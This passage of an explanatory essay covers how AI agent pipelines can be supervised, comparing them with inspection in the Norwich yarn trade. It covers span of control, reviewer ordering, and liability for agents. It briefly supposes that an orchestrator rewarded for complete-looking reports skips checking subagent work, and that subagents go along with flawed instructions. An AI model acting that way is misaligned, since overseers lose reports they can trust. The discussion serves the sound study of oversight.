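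The person best placed to check may also have little reason to do so. In the earlier example, a check that cost 1 saved 1.8 when all faults were visible in single pieces. A Norwich yarnmaster who bore only a tenth of the loss from bad yarn would save himself only 0.18, so he would not check, even though checking would benefit the trade as a whole. An orchestrator could behave similarly if its training rewarded complete-looking reports, because rejecting a subagent's work would delay the report. This is easier to fix than the yarnmaster's case, since the company running the orchestrator can require checks and confirm from the trace that they happened. A company that buys finished reports from another firm may not be able to see the trace.

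The supervisor's attention is scarce in both cases, and cheap AI labour can make it scarcer. If an analyst can properly read 20 traces a day and the company's subagents produce 1,000, the analyst reads 2 per cent of them. Splitting each job into twice as many pieces might shorten each trace, but it also gives the analyst more handovers to understand.

### Borrowing from human organisations

Tomašev and colleagues treat the limit on attention as a question about span of control, meaning how many workers one manager can supervise well. They argue that the right number depends on how difficult and important the work is and how reliable the supervisors and agents are. A person might oversee hundreds of agents that sort documents but only a few that can transfer money.

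They also borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where a large difference in rank can stop a junior crew member from speaking up. An AI subagent may likewise fail to challenge its instructions because its training rewarded following instructions and pleasing users. If the bicycle company's orchestrator left out the €2,000 price limit, a subagent that noticed something strange about the request might carry on anyway. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests, especially in long chains of delegation, where each agent might otherwise pass on a mistake.

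Hadfield and Koh discuss a model for ordering reviewers who can both correct errors and introduce them. It ranks each reviewer by the probability of correcting an error divided by the probability of introducing one, and puts the highest-ranked reviewer last. Suppose a person corrects 60 per cent of errors and spoils 2 per cent of correct answers, while an AI model corrects 80 per cent and spoils 8 per cent. Their scores are 30 and 10, so the person should go last. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong initially, this order leaves 5.5 per cent wrong, compared with 8.7 per cent if the AI model goes last. The better order could change as AI models improve.

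Such models are useful only if the behaviour they assume is realistic. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) holds that general principles, such as that agents respond to incentives, apply equally to AI agents. Hadfield and Koh agree that agents are optimisers but object to simply relabelling AI agents as people in existing economic models. A reward can only partly specify what a developer wants, much as a contract cannot cover every possibility, and nobody can be sure what the trained model is optimising for. Researchers also know little about whether models have stable preferences, and findings about one generation may not hold for the next. Even small differences from human behaviour could have large effects when many agents interact.

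Organisations also rely on more than contracts and inspection. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that norms, reputation and law give people reasons for restraint that AI agents mostly lack. They warn that agents that behave well individually may not behave well as a group. This warning applies most strongly when agents have different owners, since a company that runs all the agents in its pipeline can set their rules.

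*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes designing the rules and incentives of wider markets before AI agents trade in them on a large scale. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents work under contracts with automatic penalties for failure. Such a penalty must fall on someone who minds paying it, which in practice means the agent's developer or owner. The Norwich weavers similarly fined the sellers of bad yarn and left them to deal with the spinners.

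Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. They also consider making agents legal persons with assets that a court could seize. Under registration, the responsible person or company would weigh the risk of punishment, as the spinner did. But the law rarely holds people liable for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented, and an owner who gives an agent a very general instruction may be able to foresee little of what it does.
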